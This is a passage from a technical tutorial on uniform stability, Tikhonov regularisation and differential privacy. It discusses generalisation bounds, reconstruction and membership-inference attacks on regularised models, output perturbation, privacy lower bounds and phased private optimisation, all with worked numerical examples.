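| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β√(n log(1/η)) | does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(βM log(1/η)) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β log n · log(n/η) | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | β log n · log(1/η) | log n/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β log(1/η) | 1/√n |

The constants in the 2026 bound still matter. Its explicit form gives about 0.028 in the example with 100 million records but about 2.8 with 10,000, so it guarantees nothing for datasets of ordinary size.

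The form of the bound cannot be improved using uniform stability alone. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a stable algorithm whose gap is of order β + M/√n. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extended this to small values of η with a learner whose gap matches the 2026 upper bound up to constants. That learner uses exponentially many random features, one of which occasionally lines up with the training records by chance. It is very different from ridge regression, and Dewasurendra notes that extra information about an algorithm, such as curvature, could give a better guarantee.

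Tikhonov regularisation supplies that curvature. For losses that are ρ-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2009 that the excess risk of ERM is of order ρ²/(λn) on average. The simplest way to get a bound that holds for all but a fraction η of training sets is to multiply this one by 1/η, which is 1,000 for η = 0.001. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) replaced 1/η with log n · log(1/η). *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the log n here as well, leaving a multiplier of log(1/η), which is about 7 for η = 0.001.

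The theorem applies to regularised ERM if the quadratic term counts as part of each record's loss and ρ bounds the slope of the whole loss, including that term. It then bounds the excess risk on the regularised problem, and returning to the original problem adds at most λR²/2, as before. With the best λ, the total is of order ρR√(log(1/η)/n), so the trade-off holds for nearly every training set with a small extra factor. Unlike the bounds on the gap, this bound has no separate sampling term. Even a fixed model's training loss differs by chance from its expected loss, but excess risk compares two models, and they share much of that chance error.

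### Where the bounds are too pessimistic

All these guarantees hold for every distribution, and β is defined by the worst dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that this makes uniform stability easy to use in proofs but can make it too strong a requirement for large non-convex models. Uniform stability also fails for simple classifiers. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the data never affect the predictions.

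Averaging over datasets gives a more useful answer. Suppose a classifier assigns each new record the majority label among its five nearest training records. When one of 10,000 training records is removed, the expected change in the loss on a new record is at most 0.00036. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for this averaged notion of stability then implies, with 95 per cent probability, that the true error rate exceeds the leave-one-out error (the error when each training record is classified using the other 9,999) by at most 0.15. Testing on fresh data gives a tighter bound. With 1,000 held-out records and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the average test loss by at most 0.04 with the same probability.

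The worst-case view can also lead to a λ that is much too large. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and y is equal to x or to 0 with equal probability. The best coefficient is 0.5, and the excess risk of any other w is (w − 0.5)². If the analyst knows only that x, y and w lie between −1 and 1, then ρ = 4 and R = 1. With 10,000 records, balancing the trade-off gives λ = 0.08 and a guarantee that the expected excess risk is at most 0.08. The actual expected excess risk at that λ is about 0.0004. Plain least squares reduces it to 0.000025, and the λ that predicts best is 0.0002, 400 times smaller than 0.08.

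The recommendation is so far off because the trade-off allows for the possibility that the loss is flat. In this example x² is always 1, so the squared loss is already 2-strongly convex and the quadratic term is hardly necessary. An analyst who knew this could set λ = 0 and use the curvature of the loss in the stability bound, which would guarantee an expected excess risk of at most 0.0016. The theoretical λ can also be too small. If y had mean zero and did not depend on x, the best coefficient would be 0, and every increase in λ would improve the predictions.

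## Is a stable learning algorithm already private?

No. Every differentially private algorithm is stable, but a stable algorithm can reveal a training record exactly. Stability keeps the effect of one record small, but even a tiny effect is easy to detect if nothing hides it.

### Private algorithms are stable

Let A be an ε-differentially private learning algorithm, and suppose the loss always lies between 0 and B. A is randomised, so its loss on a record z means the average over its random choices. For any threshold t, the event that the loss on z exceeds t is an event about the output. Its probability on a dataset S is therefore at most e^ε times its probability on a neighbouring dataset S′. Adding up these probabilities over all thresholds gives the average loss:

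E[ℓ(A(S), z)] = ∫₀ᴮ Pr[ℓ(A(S), z) > t] dt ≤ e^ε ∫₀ᴮ Pr[ℓ(A(S′), z) > t] dt = e^ε E[ℓ(A(S′), z)].

Subtracting E[ℓ(A(S′), z)] from both sides shows that one average loss exceeds the other by at most (e^ε − 1)E[ℓ(A(S′), z)], which is at most B(e^ε − 1). Swapping S and S′ gives the reverse bound, so A has uniform stability B(e^ε − 1). Wu and colleagues state this result for any loss whose absolute value is at most B.

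For ε = 0.1 the bound is about 0.105B. For ε = 1 it is 1.72B, which is useless because the loss can never change by more than B. Privacy also limits the probability of each event's complement, and the two limits together imply that no event's probability can change by more than (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The stability bound then becomes B(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46B for ε = 1. Randomised response reaches the limit on the change in probability. With ε = ln 3, changing one person's true answer moves the probability of a "yes" from 3/4 to 1/4.

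The expected generalisation gap is at most the uniform stability, so privacy also implies generalisation. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the expected training loss is within 0.05 of the expected loss on new records. Dwork et al. proved in 2015 that private analyses generalise with high probability, even when the analyst chooses each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

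These results need neither convexity nor a Lipschitz condition, so they cover models that the proofs for Tikhonov regularisation do not. However, the bound depends only on ε, so it does not improve with more data, unlike the stability bound for regularised ERM with a fixed λ.

### Stable algorithms need not be private

Wu and colleagues give a simple example of a stable algorithm that is not private. Suppose the loss is the same constant for every model and every record, and the algorithm returns a model h₁ on one dataset and a different model h₂ on a neighbouring one. The algorithm's uniform stability is 0, the best possible value, yet anyone who sees the output can tell which of the two datasets produced it. Adding a small amount of noise may not help, because h₁ and h₂ can be arbitrarily far apart.

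The clinic's plain ERM fails to be private for the same reason as the constant-loss example, and so does every deterministic algorithm whose output depends on its data. If two datasets of the same size give different outputs, we can turn one into the other by replacing one record at a time. At some step the output must change, say from w to w′, and the datasets before and after that step are neighbours. No finite ε satisfies the privacy definition for this pair, and the relaxed definition also fails unless δ = 1, which gives no privacy guarantee.

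Regularised ERM is deterministic for every λ. A larger λ brings its outputs w and w′ closer together, but differential privacy is defined by the probabilities of outputs, not the distance between them.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) describes an attacker who knows the training algorithm and every record except one, for which there are two candidates. The attacker trains a model with each candidate and checks which one matches the released model. If the algorithm is deterministic and the two models differ, the attack always identifies the missing record.

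### Recovering a record from a regularised average

An attacker often doesn't need a list of candidates. Suppose the clinic publishes a regularised average of 1,000 doses, each between −1 and 1. It minimises (1/n) Σ(w − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)w², and the solution is

w = Σyᵢ / (n(1 + λ/2)).

With λ = 0.05 the divisor is 1,025, so changing one dose moves w by at most 2/1,025, or about 0.002. But if someone knows 999 of the doses, which add up to 205.3, and the clinic publishes w = 0.2, they can work out the missing dose. All 1,000 doses must add up to 0.2 × 1,025 = 205, so the missing dose is −0.3.

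Stronger regularisation does not prevent this attack. With λ = 2, the divisor is 2,000 and one dose moves w by at most 0.001, but the attacker multiplies by 2,000 instead. Adding patients does not help either, for the same reason.

How accurately the attacker can recover the dose depends only on the precision of the published number. Six decimal places are enough to recover it to within about 0.0005. With two decimal places the uncertainty is about 5 in either direction, which is more than the whole range of doses, so the attacker usually learns little. But rounding is deterministic, and it can still reveal the sign of the dose. If the known doses add up to 210.125, then w is above 0.205 when the missing dose is positive and below 0.205 when it is negative, so the clinic publishes 0.21 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

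Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, prove the same result for a simple classifier. Each record is an embedding, a list of numbers that a public neural network computes from a text or an image. The classifier stores one vector per class and assigns a new record to the class with the nearest vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between each record and its class's vector, plus the quadratic term, so the vector for class c is

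μ_c = 2S_c / (2n_c + λn),

where S_c is the sum of the n_c records in that class. Replacing a record with another from the same class, a distance r away, moves the model by at most 2r/(2 + λn). With 10,000 records and their λ of 0.01, this is about 0.02r.

An informed attacker first computes what each class vector would be without the missing record. The missing record belongs to the class whose published vector differs from this value. The attacker then multiplies that published vector by (2n_c + λn)/2 and subtracts the known records in the class, which leaves the missing record. The label stays hidden only if the missing record exactly equals what its class vector would have been without it. The attack recovers the record's embedding, not the original text or image.

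### Logistic regression and the first-order condition

Logistic regression has no formula for its solution, but the attacker can use the condition that the gradient is zero at the minimum. Let y be 0 or 1, and let p be the probability that the model w assigns to y = 1 for the missing record x. The gradient of the logistic loss on this record is (p − y)x. At the minimiser of the regularised objective, the gradients of all the losses and of the quadratic term add up to zero:

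(p − y)x + Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ + nλw = 0,

where the sum runs over the known records. The attacker can compute the last two terms, whose total is a vector G. Therefore (p − y)x = −G.

Most models include an intercept, so the first entry of every x is 1. The first entry of −G is then p − y, and dividing −G by it gives x. The attacker can now compute p from x and w, and then y.

For example, suppose the intercept is 0.5, the coefficient of the single measurement is 1, and G = (0.310, 0.093). Then the measurement is 0.093/0.310 = 0.3, so the model gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. Since p − y = −0.31, the label y is 1.

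Balle and colleagues prove that this works for a broad family of models, including linear, ridge and logistic regression. It works whether or not the model overfits, because the equation holds at every exact minimum. In linear regression it fails if the model fits the missing record perfectly, since p − y is then zero. For unregularised linear regression without an intercept, they give an attack that requires the attacker to know y and leaves two possible values of x.

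The attack needs an accurate minimum. With 10,000 records, a solver that stops when the gradient of the average objective has length 10⁻⁶ leaves an error of up to 0.01 in G, which changes the recovered measurement in the example by about 0.03. A gradient of length 10⁻⁴ leaves an error of up to 1, which is larger than p − y and ruins the calculation. Even then, an attacker who knows the software and its settings can train on each candidate and compare the results.

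### Measurements of reconstruction

Balle and colleagues tested reconstruction on neural networks, where no closed formula exists. Their attacker trains many models, each with a different substitute for the unknown image, and then trains another network to guess the image from a model's parameters. On handwritten digits, the average squared error per pixel was 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for the closest image the attacker already had. On small colour photographs the two figures were 0.0049 and 0.0291, and increasing the known images from 5,000 to 50,000 did not make the attack less accurate.

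These networks had no quadratic term, so the experiment doesn't test Tikhonov regularisation. But it shows that good generalisation doesn't prevent reconstruction, because the digit models' accuracy on training data was within one percentage point of their accuracy on new data. When the attacker did not know the random starting parameters, the error rose to 0.0695 and the attack on digits failed, but this does not guarantee protection against better attacks.

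Differential privacy does limit how well an attacker can guess a training record from the model. If the attacker's best guess without the model is right with probability κ, Balle and colleagues show that seeing an ε-differentially private model raises this to at most κe^ε. With ten equally likely candidates and ε = 1, the limit is 27 per cent. They also prove a converse. Suppose an attacker has two candidates and favours one by odds of e^ε to 1, which for ε = 1 means 73 per cent certainty. If seeing the model never lets the attacker do better than choosing the favourite, for any two candidates and any known records, then the algorithm is ε-differentially private.

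Margaryan and Gupta measured how often an informed attacker picks the right record from ten candidates after the trainer adds noise to the class vectors. Without noise the attacker would always be right, and by chance would be right 10 per cent of the time. With noise that hides any replacement within the same class, at δ = 10⁻⁶, the success rates on seven datasets were:

| Privacy level | Attacker's success rate | Theoretical upper limit |
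|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 9 to 15% | 20% |
| ε = 8 | 11 to 34% | 60% |

The proposed method hides only replacements within a chosen distance r, which requires less noise. Success rates with this method were 8 to 18 per cent for ε = 2 and 10 to 41 per cent for ε = 8.

### How much noise does a stable algorithm need?

Uniform stability alone does not limit the noise required, as the constant-loss example shows. *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2020) shows that adding strong convexity does. If ERM has uniform stability β and the loss is λ-strongly convex, ERM's sensitivity is at most √(2β/λ).

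The argument starts from the same inequality as the exchange proof. For the minimisers v and v′ on S and S′,

(λ/2)‖v − v′‖² ≤ L_S(v′) − L_S(v).

The right-hand side is an average of n differences in loss, each at most β, so rearranging gives the bound. Averaging first avoids a problem in the published proof, which applies the first inequality to each record separately. That step is not valid in general because the minimiser of an average need not minimise the loss on every record.

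The noise therefore grows like √β, so halving it requires β to be four times smaller. For regularised ERM, this estimate is much larger than necessary. With n = 10,000, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the stability bound is β = 0.002, which gives a sensitivity estimate of √(2β/λ) = 0.2. The direct sensitivity bound, 2ρ/(λn), is 0.002, a hundred times smaller.

The bound is loose because it treats all n differences as if each could be as large as β. The objectives for S and S′ share every term except one, so adding their strong-convexity inequalities cancels the shared terms and leaves λ‖v − v′‖² ≤ 2β/n. The sensitivity is then at most √(2β/(λn)), which is 0.002 in the example and matches the direct bound. Either way, the bound gives the amount of noise that would make the model private, but without that noise the model is as exposed as before.

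### Does regularisation without noise reduce membership inference?

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker usually knows far less than Balle and colleagues assume, perhaps only the model's predictions and the kind of data it was trained on. Researchers often expect regularisation to make this harder, because an overfitted model behaves differently on its training records than on new ones.

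*Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a larger λ reduced the attacker's advantage in linear regression experiments with ten records and five features. The advantage is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of other records that the attacker mistakes for training records.

Ridge regularisation can make it easier to tell whether a record was used to train a linear model when the model has more parameters than training records. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) prove this for normally distributed data and an attacker who sees a record's features and the model's prediction, but not the true outcome. The attack can work even without regularisation. The unregularised model reproduces the outcomes of its training records exactly, so those predictions vary as much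 as the outcomes do. Its predictions for new records vary less as the number of parameters grows, so a prediction far from zero suggests a training record.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model has γ parameters per record and uses only a small part of the available features. Without regularisation, the variance of predictions is γ − 1 times as large for training records as for new ones. As λ grows without limit, all predictions shrink towards zero, but this ratio rises towards γ + 1. The attacker knows λ and can allow for the shrinkage, so only the ratio matters. With γ = 3, the attacker's advantage rises from about 0.17 to about 0.32.

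For neural networks, most experiments find that the quadratic term makes little difference:

- *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tested several defences on small networks trained on shopping and hospital data. The attack largely withstood them. The paper calls regularisation "necessary and useful" but warns that a λ large enough to stop the attack could badly reduce accuracy.
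- *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) lists weight decay among the ineffective defences and random cropping of images among the effective ones. Label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly softened labels, improved both generalisation and the attack, so less overfitting doesn't always mean less leakage.
- *LoRA-Leak* (2025) applied weight decay to language models fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters. Strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed the best attack's score by less than 0.01. The models' performance hardly changed either, so these strengths may simply have been too weak to matter.
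- *ImpMIA* (2025) attacked image classifiers with and without weight decay of 0.0001, and the score was 0.81 in both cases.

The score in the last two experiments is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random new one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Why average success can mislead

The leak behind the score of 0.81 is uneven. The attack identifies some people's records almost with certainty but reveals little about most others. *ImpMIA* also reports the share of training records the attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent of other records. This share was 2.76 per cent with weight decay and 2.93 per cent without it. Given equal numbers of training records and other records, 276 out of every 277 records flagged at this threshold with weight decay would be training records.

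An attack can also expose some records completely even if its average accuracy is close to chance. For example, one that identifies one training record in a thousand with certainty and guesses the rest has an overall accuracy barely above 50 per cent. Tan and colleagues note that the attacker's advantage is an average of this kind, whereas differential privacy protects every record in every dataset.

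Low attack success may also reflect a weak attack. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* uses a measure based on a model's internals to show that the model can remain vulnerable when all existing attacks fail.

How much the clinic's average of 1,000 doses reveals depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose the doses are normally distributed and, besides the average, the attacker knows only that distribution and one person's dose. The attacker's advantage in guessing whether that person is among the 1,000 is about 0.01 on average, and about 0.06 for someone whose dose is five standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who knows the other 999 doses can calculate the last one from the published average.

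## How does noise added to the learned model turn stability into privacy?

An attacker who knows 999 of the clinic's 1,000 doses can work out the last one because each dataset produces exactly one regularised average. Output perturbation prevents exact recovery by adding a random number to the average before the clinic publishes it. One dose can move the average by at most 2/1,025, or about 0.002, so for ε = 1 the random number needs an average size of only about 0.002. The published average is still accurate enough to use. But the attacker has to multiply it by 1,025 to recover the missing dose, which also multiplies the noise. The recovered dose is off by 2 on average, although the doses only range from −1 to 1.

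### The algorithm and its privacy proof

For a model with d parameters, output perturbation has three steps:

1. Find the minimiser v of the regularised objective L_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².
2. Draw a noise vector κ with density proportional to exp(−ε‖κ‖/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity or any upper bound on it.
3. Publish v + κ.

To see why this is private, let S and S′ be neighbouring datasets with minimisers v and v′. The algorithm publishes a particular vector w on S if it draws κ = w − v, and on S′ if it draws κ = w − v′. The ratio of the two densities is

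exp(−ε‖w − v‖/Δ) / exp(−ε‖w − v′‖/Δ) = exp(ε(‖w − v′‖ − ‖w − v‖)/Δ).

By the triangle inequality, the two lengths on the right differ by at most ‖v − v′‖, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε for every w, and integrating the densities over any set of outputs gives ε-differential privacy.

This proof, by Chaudhuri and colleagues, uses the regularisation strength λ only to bound ‖v − v′‖ by Δ = 2ρ/(λn). If the loss is convex but not strongly convex and λ is zero, there may be no finite bound, in which case the proof fails.

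The proof also requires Δ to be the same for every dataset. If the analyst estimated Δ by removing each record in turn and measuring how far the model moves, the amount of noise would depend on the data, and the ratio above would no longer hold.

Setting Δ larger than necessary keeps the model private but makes it less accurate. For linear regression with ‖w‖ ≤ R, Wu and colleagues set Δ = (12R + 8)/(λn), because they use the constant from the exchange proof and also count the slope of the quadratic term. The smaller bound, (4R + 4)/(λn), is also valid, so for R = 1 their algorithm adds 2.5 times as much noise as necessary.

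### How long is the noise vector?

The noise density is highest at κ = 0, but when κ has many coordinates it rarely lands near 0 because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^(d−1), so the length of κ has density proportional to r^(d−1) exp(−εr/Δ). This is a gamma distribution with mean dΔ/ε and standard deviation √d·Δ/ε. The sum of d independent exponential variables with mean Δ/ε has the same distribution, so an easy way to generate the noise is to add up d such variables to get the length and then pick a direction at random.

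With Δ = 2ρ/(λn), the mean length of the noise is 2ρd/(λnε). Halving λ doubles this length, and doubling the number of records halves it. For a million records, 100 parameters, ε = 1, ρ = 1 and λ = 0.02, the sensitivity is 0.0001 and the mean length is 0.01, so each coefficient moves by about 0.001.

Wu and colleagues use a simple guarantee that the noise vector's length is at most d ln(d/γ)Δ/ε with probability 1 − γ. For 100 parameters and γ = 0.05, this limit is 7.6 times the mean length, while the true 95 per cent limit is only 1.2 times the mean. Their guarantee therefore makes the noise seem much larger than it is.

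The relaxed definition, with a small δ, permits Gaussian noise, whose length grows like √d instead of d. A standard deviation of 5Δ in each coordinate gives ε = 1 with δ below 2 × 10⁻⁸. The typical length is then 50Δ for 100 parameters and 500Δ for 10,000, compared with 100Δ and 10,000Δ for the noise above. The classical formula for the Gaussian standard deviation guarantees privacy only for ε up to 1, so Lowy and Razaviyayn use a newer one that works for every ε.

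### What the noise costs in accuracy

If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, adding κ to the model changes the loss on any record by at most ρ‖κ‖. The noise therefore adds at most 2ρ²d/(λnε) to the expected loss. The earlier bound on the excess risk of regularised ERM had one term for the pull towards zero and one for the generalisation gap. With the cost of the noise it becomes

E[L(v + κ)] − L(w*) ≤ λR²/2 + (2ρ²/(λn))(1 + d/ε).

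The right-hand side is smallest at λ = (2ρ/R)√((1 + d/ε)/n), where it equals

2ρR√((1 + d/ε)/n).

When d/ε is large, this bound is of order √(d/(nε)). Without privacy the bound was 2ρR/√n, so privacy weakens the guarantee as much as dividing the number of records by 1 + d/ε would. For example, with 100 parameters and ε = 1, a million records give the same bound as about 9,900 records without privacy, which is 0.020 when ρ = R = 1.

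The best λ also rises from 0.002 to 0.020. Keeping the non-private value would give a bound of 0.102, almost all of it from the noise. These values of λ rest on worst-case constants, so they are only a starting point in practice.

Wu and colleagues proved a bound of this order for every convex Lipschitz problem with bounded parameters. For training loss, Lowy and Razaviyayn give the explicit bound 8.5ρR√(d/(nε)), which is 0.085 in the example.

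If the loss on every record is already μ-strongly convex, the analyst can leave out the quadratic term and use Δ = 2ρ/(μn). The term λR²/2 disappears from the risk bound, and the excess risk is at most (2ρ²/(μn))(1 + d/ε), which is of order d/(nε). With ρ = μ = 1, the bound in the example falls to 0.0002.

All these bounds assume that the noise raises the loss as steeply as the Lipschitz condition allows, which is too pessimistic for a smooth loss. The noise is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so its first-order effects cancel on average, leaving only the effect of curvature. If the gradient of the loss is β-Lipschitz, the noise adds at most (β/2)E‖κ‖² = (β/2)d(d + 1)Δ²/ε² to the expected loss. Logistic regression on records of length at most 1 has ρ = 1 and β = 1/4. For a million records and λ = 0.003, the smooth-loss bound is 0.0027, about a seventh of the general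 bound.

### The best possible rates

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds*, proved limits on the accuracy of every private algorithm. For ε-differential privacy they adapted an argument by Hardt and Talwar, and a simplified version follows.

Let the loss be ℓ(w, z) = −w·z, with w and z of length at most 1. Choose a large collection of unit vectors, any two of which are at least 60 degrees apart. In 100 dimensions, it can contain more than ten million vectors. For each vector u in the collection, build a dataset with m copies of u and n − m records equal to zero. The average loss is −(m/n)u·w, which is smallest at w = u. A model whose training loss is within 0.13m/n of the minimum must point within 30 degrees of u, so no model can be this accurate on two of the datasets.

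Suppose a private algorithm were this accurate at least half the time on every dataset in the collection. Any two of the datasets differ in m records, so the probability of any outcome differs between them by a factor of at most e^(mε). On any one dataset, the algorithm's output would therefore be within 30 degrees of each of the ten million vectors with a probability of at least e^(−mε)/2. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but for ε = 1 and m = 15 they would add up to about 1.5.

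So for some dataset, the excess training loss is at least 2/n with probability at least 1/2. The number of vectors grows exponentially with d, so m can grow in proportion to d/ε. Any ε-differentially private algorithm therefore has a worst-case excess training loss of at least order d/(nε). This bound holds only up to a constant factor. In the example, the argument gives 2/n, while d/(nε) is 100/n.

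The table compares this limit with output perturbation. It gives orders of magnitude for the excess training loss, without constants, and its values for a million records, 100 parameters and ε = 1.

| Loss | Output perturbation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | √(d/(nε)) = 0.01 | d/(nε) = 0.0001 |
| Convex and smooth | (d/(nε))^(2/3) = 0.002 | d/(nε) = 0.0001 |
| Strongly convex | d/(nε) = 0.0001 | (d/(nε))² = 10⁻⁸ |
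| Strongly convex and smooth | (d/(nε))² = 10⁻⁸ | (d/(nε))² = 10⁻⁸ |

Output perturbation is as good as any private algorithm, up to constants, when the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Lowy and Razaviyayn derived the method's rates for smooth losses and extended the lower bound to those losses.

Bassily and colleagues also gave algorithms that nearly reach the lower bounds. For convex losses they used the exponential mechanism, a method by McSherry and Talwar that draws the model at random and makes better models more likely. The density of w is proportional to exp(−(εn/(4ρR))L_S(w)). The average excess training loss is at most 4ρRd/(nε), or 0.0004 in the example. However, drawing from this distribution is slow, with a running time that Wu and colleagues put at order n³. They left the method out of their experiments.

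For strongly convex losses, they combined the two methods. Output perturbation first locates the true minimiser to within about d/(μnε), and the exponential mechanism then searches only a ball of that radius. Its error is proportional to the radius, so the excess training loss falls to about the square of d/(nε).

On new data, the 1/√n limit for learning without privacy also applies, so the best order for convex losses is 1/√n + d/(nε). In the example this is 0.0011, compared with 0.01 for output perturbation. The 2014 paper reached this order only for generalised linear models, where the loss depends on w only through the product w·x, as in logistic regression. For other convex losses, its guarantee on new data was of order √(d/(nε)), the same as output perturbation.

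### Closing the gap by regularising repeatedly

Feldman, Koren and Talwar closed this gap under (ε, δ)-differential privacy in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020). Their method solves a sequence of regularised problems, each centred on the noisy solution to the previous one. They used Gaussian noise, but the same idea works with the noise described above.

The analyst divides the records into batches of n/2, n/4, n/8 and so on, and starts from w₀ = 0. In phase i, the analyst finds the minimiser vᵢ of

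(average loss on batch i) + (λᵢ/2)‖w − wᵢ₋₁‖²,

adds noise κᵢ and calls the result wᵢ. The strength λᵢ grows eightfold with each phase. For a million records there are about 20 phases, and the analyst publishes the last wᵢ.

The whole sequence is as private as one phase. Each record belongs to a single batch, so replacing it directly affects only one noisy answer. Later phases use that answer but never the record, which makes them post-processing. Centring the quadratic term on the earlier answer wᵢ₋₁ does not add to the sensitivity, because wᵢ₋₁ depends only on earlier batches. It stays fixed when one record in batch i changes, so the quadratic term still cancels.

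Accuracy improves because each phase corrects the noise of the phase before. The bound on the excess risk of regularised ERM holds for comparison with any model u that does not depend on the current batch:

E[L(vᵢ)] ≤ L(u) + (λᵢ/2)‖u − wᵢ₋₁‖² + 2ρ²/(λᵢnᵢ),

where nᵢ is the size of batch i. In phase 1, u is the best model w*, which is at most R away from the starting point. In every later phase, u is vᵢ₋₁, the previous answer before noise, and its distance from the centre is exactly the length of the previous noise. The noise from phase i − 1 therefore costs (λᵢ/2)‖κᵢ₋₁‖² instead of ρ‖κᵢ₋₁‖. Squaring makes a short vector's cost very small.

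For a million records, 100 parameters and ε = ρ = R = 1, the best strengths for this bound give the following values:

| Phase | Records | λ | Mean length of noise | Cost of that noise in the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0.0036 | 0.11 | 0.00018 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.23 | 0.0069 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 1.9 | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |

If the analyst published the answer from phase 1, the noise could raise the expected loss by 0.11, but using that answer as the starting point for phase 2 adds only 0.00018. The regularisation strength can grow so quickly because the centre is already close to a good model, so a strong pull towards it does little harm. The noise is negligible by the last phase.

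The contributions of all phases add up to an excess risk of at most 0.0036, compared with 0.020 for a single round of output perturbation. In general the total is of order 1/√n + d/(nε), which matches the lower bound for new data. Feldman, Koren and Talwar also showed that, for sufficiently smooth losses, their algorithms need to compute a number of gradients only proportional to n.

### The quadratic term as a Gaussian prior

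The exponential mechanism in the 2014 paper has no quadratic term. Gopi, Lee and Liu added one in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism* (2022). Their algorithm draws w with density proportional to

exp(−k(L_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²)),

where a larger k concentrates the draw on better models. The factor exp(−kλ‖w‖²/2) is the density of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(kλ) in each coordinate. The algorithm therefore works like Bayesian inference: the analyst starts from a Gaussian prior belief that the parameters are near zero, updates it with the data, and publishes one random draw from the result. The randomness of the draw provides the privacy, so the analyst adds no noise afterwards.

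Gopi, Lee and Liu proved that the distributions for two neighbouring datasets are no easier to tell apart than two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are

(2ρ/n)√(k/λ)

apart. The 2ρ/n is the steepest possible slope of the difference between the two objectives, as in the gradient proof of the sensitivity bound. The quadratic term again supplies the curvature that the proof requires. As λ falls to zero, the distance between the means grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

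If F is convex, a draw from a density proportional to exp(−kF) has a value of F that is, on average, within d/k of the minimum. The average excess training loss is therefore at most d/k + λR²/2.

Means 0.2 apart correspond to ε = 1 with δ below 2 × 10⁻⁸. With a million records, 100 parameters and ρ = R = 1, the best choice is λ = 0.00014 and k = 1.4 million, and the excess training loss is at most 0.00014. This bound is of order √d/(nε), apart from a factor that depends on δ, and matches the lower bound that Bassily and colleagues proved for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For the same privacy, output perturbation with Gaussian noise has a bound of 0.014, which is a hundred times larger.

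The algorithm is also much faster than the 2014 version. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about n·min(d, n) evaluations of the loss on single records. In the example, that is 100 million evaluations, or 100 passes over the data. Gopi, Lee and Liu showed that any method that only evaluates losses needs nearly as many evaluations.

### Adding noise after stochastic gradient descent

Output perturbation as described so far needs either the exact minimiser or a larger Δ to cover the solver's error. Xi Wu, Fengan Li and colleagues avoided both requirements in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (2017) by calculating the sensitivity of the training procedure itself.

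Stochastic gradient descent goes through the records in random order. At step t it takes one record z and replaces w with w − ηₜ(∇ℓ(w, z) + λw), where ηₜ is the step size. Suppose two copies of the procedure run on neighbouring datasets in the same order. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, each step where both copies use the same record multiplies the distance between their models by at most 1 − ηₜλ. When they reach the exchanged record, the step can also add up to 2ρηₜ to the distance.

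With ηₜ = 1/(λt), an exchanged record at step j adds at most 2ρ/(λj) to the distance. The remaining steps multiply this by

(1 − 1/(j + 1))(1 − 1/(j + 2)) ⋯ (1 − 1/n) = j/n.

The final distance is at most 2ρ/(λn), whatever the position j. An early record has a large effect when the procedure reaches it, but more steps then shrink that effect. With several passes over the data, each pass contributes proportionally less, so the total stays the same. The published method also caps the step size at the start of training, which doesn't change the bound.

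This bound is the same as for the exact minimiser, so the analyst can stop after a single pass and add the same amount of noise. The training code needs no changes, because the noise comes only at the end. Without the quadratic term, nothing shrinks the distance, and each pass with a constant step size η can add another 2ρη. Ten passes with η = 0.001 and ρ = 1 give a sensitivity of up to 0.02. With the term, λ = 0.02 and a million records, the bound is 0.0001 for any number of passes.

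Unlike Lowy and Razaviyayn's allowance for the solver's error, this argument needs a smooth loss.

### A proposal for shorter noise

Liu, Ji and colleagues proposed a different kind of noise for (ε, δ)-differential privacy in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (December 2025). The noise has a uniformly random direction, and its length is a constant times the absolute value of a single normal variable, whereas the length of Gaussian noise depends on d normal variables, one for each parameter. They calculate that for δ = 10⁻⁵ and very many parameters, the average squared length of their noise is 1/127 of that required by the classical Gaussian method.

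Regularised logistic regression with output perturbation reached 95.64 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.1 on RCV1, a collection of news articles. The model without noise reached 93.79 per cent.

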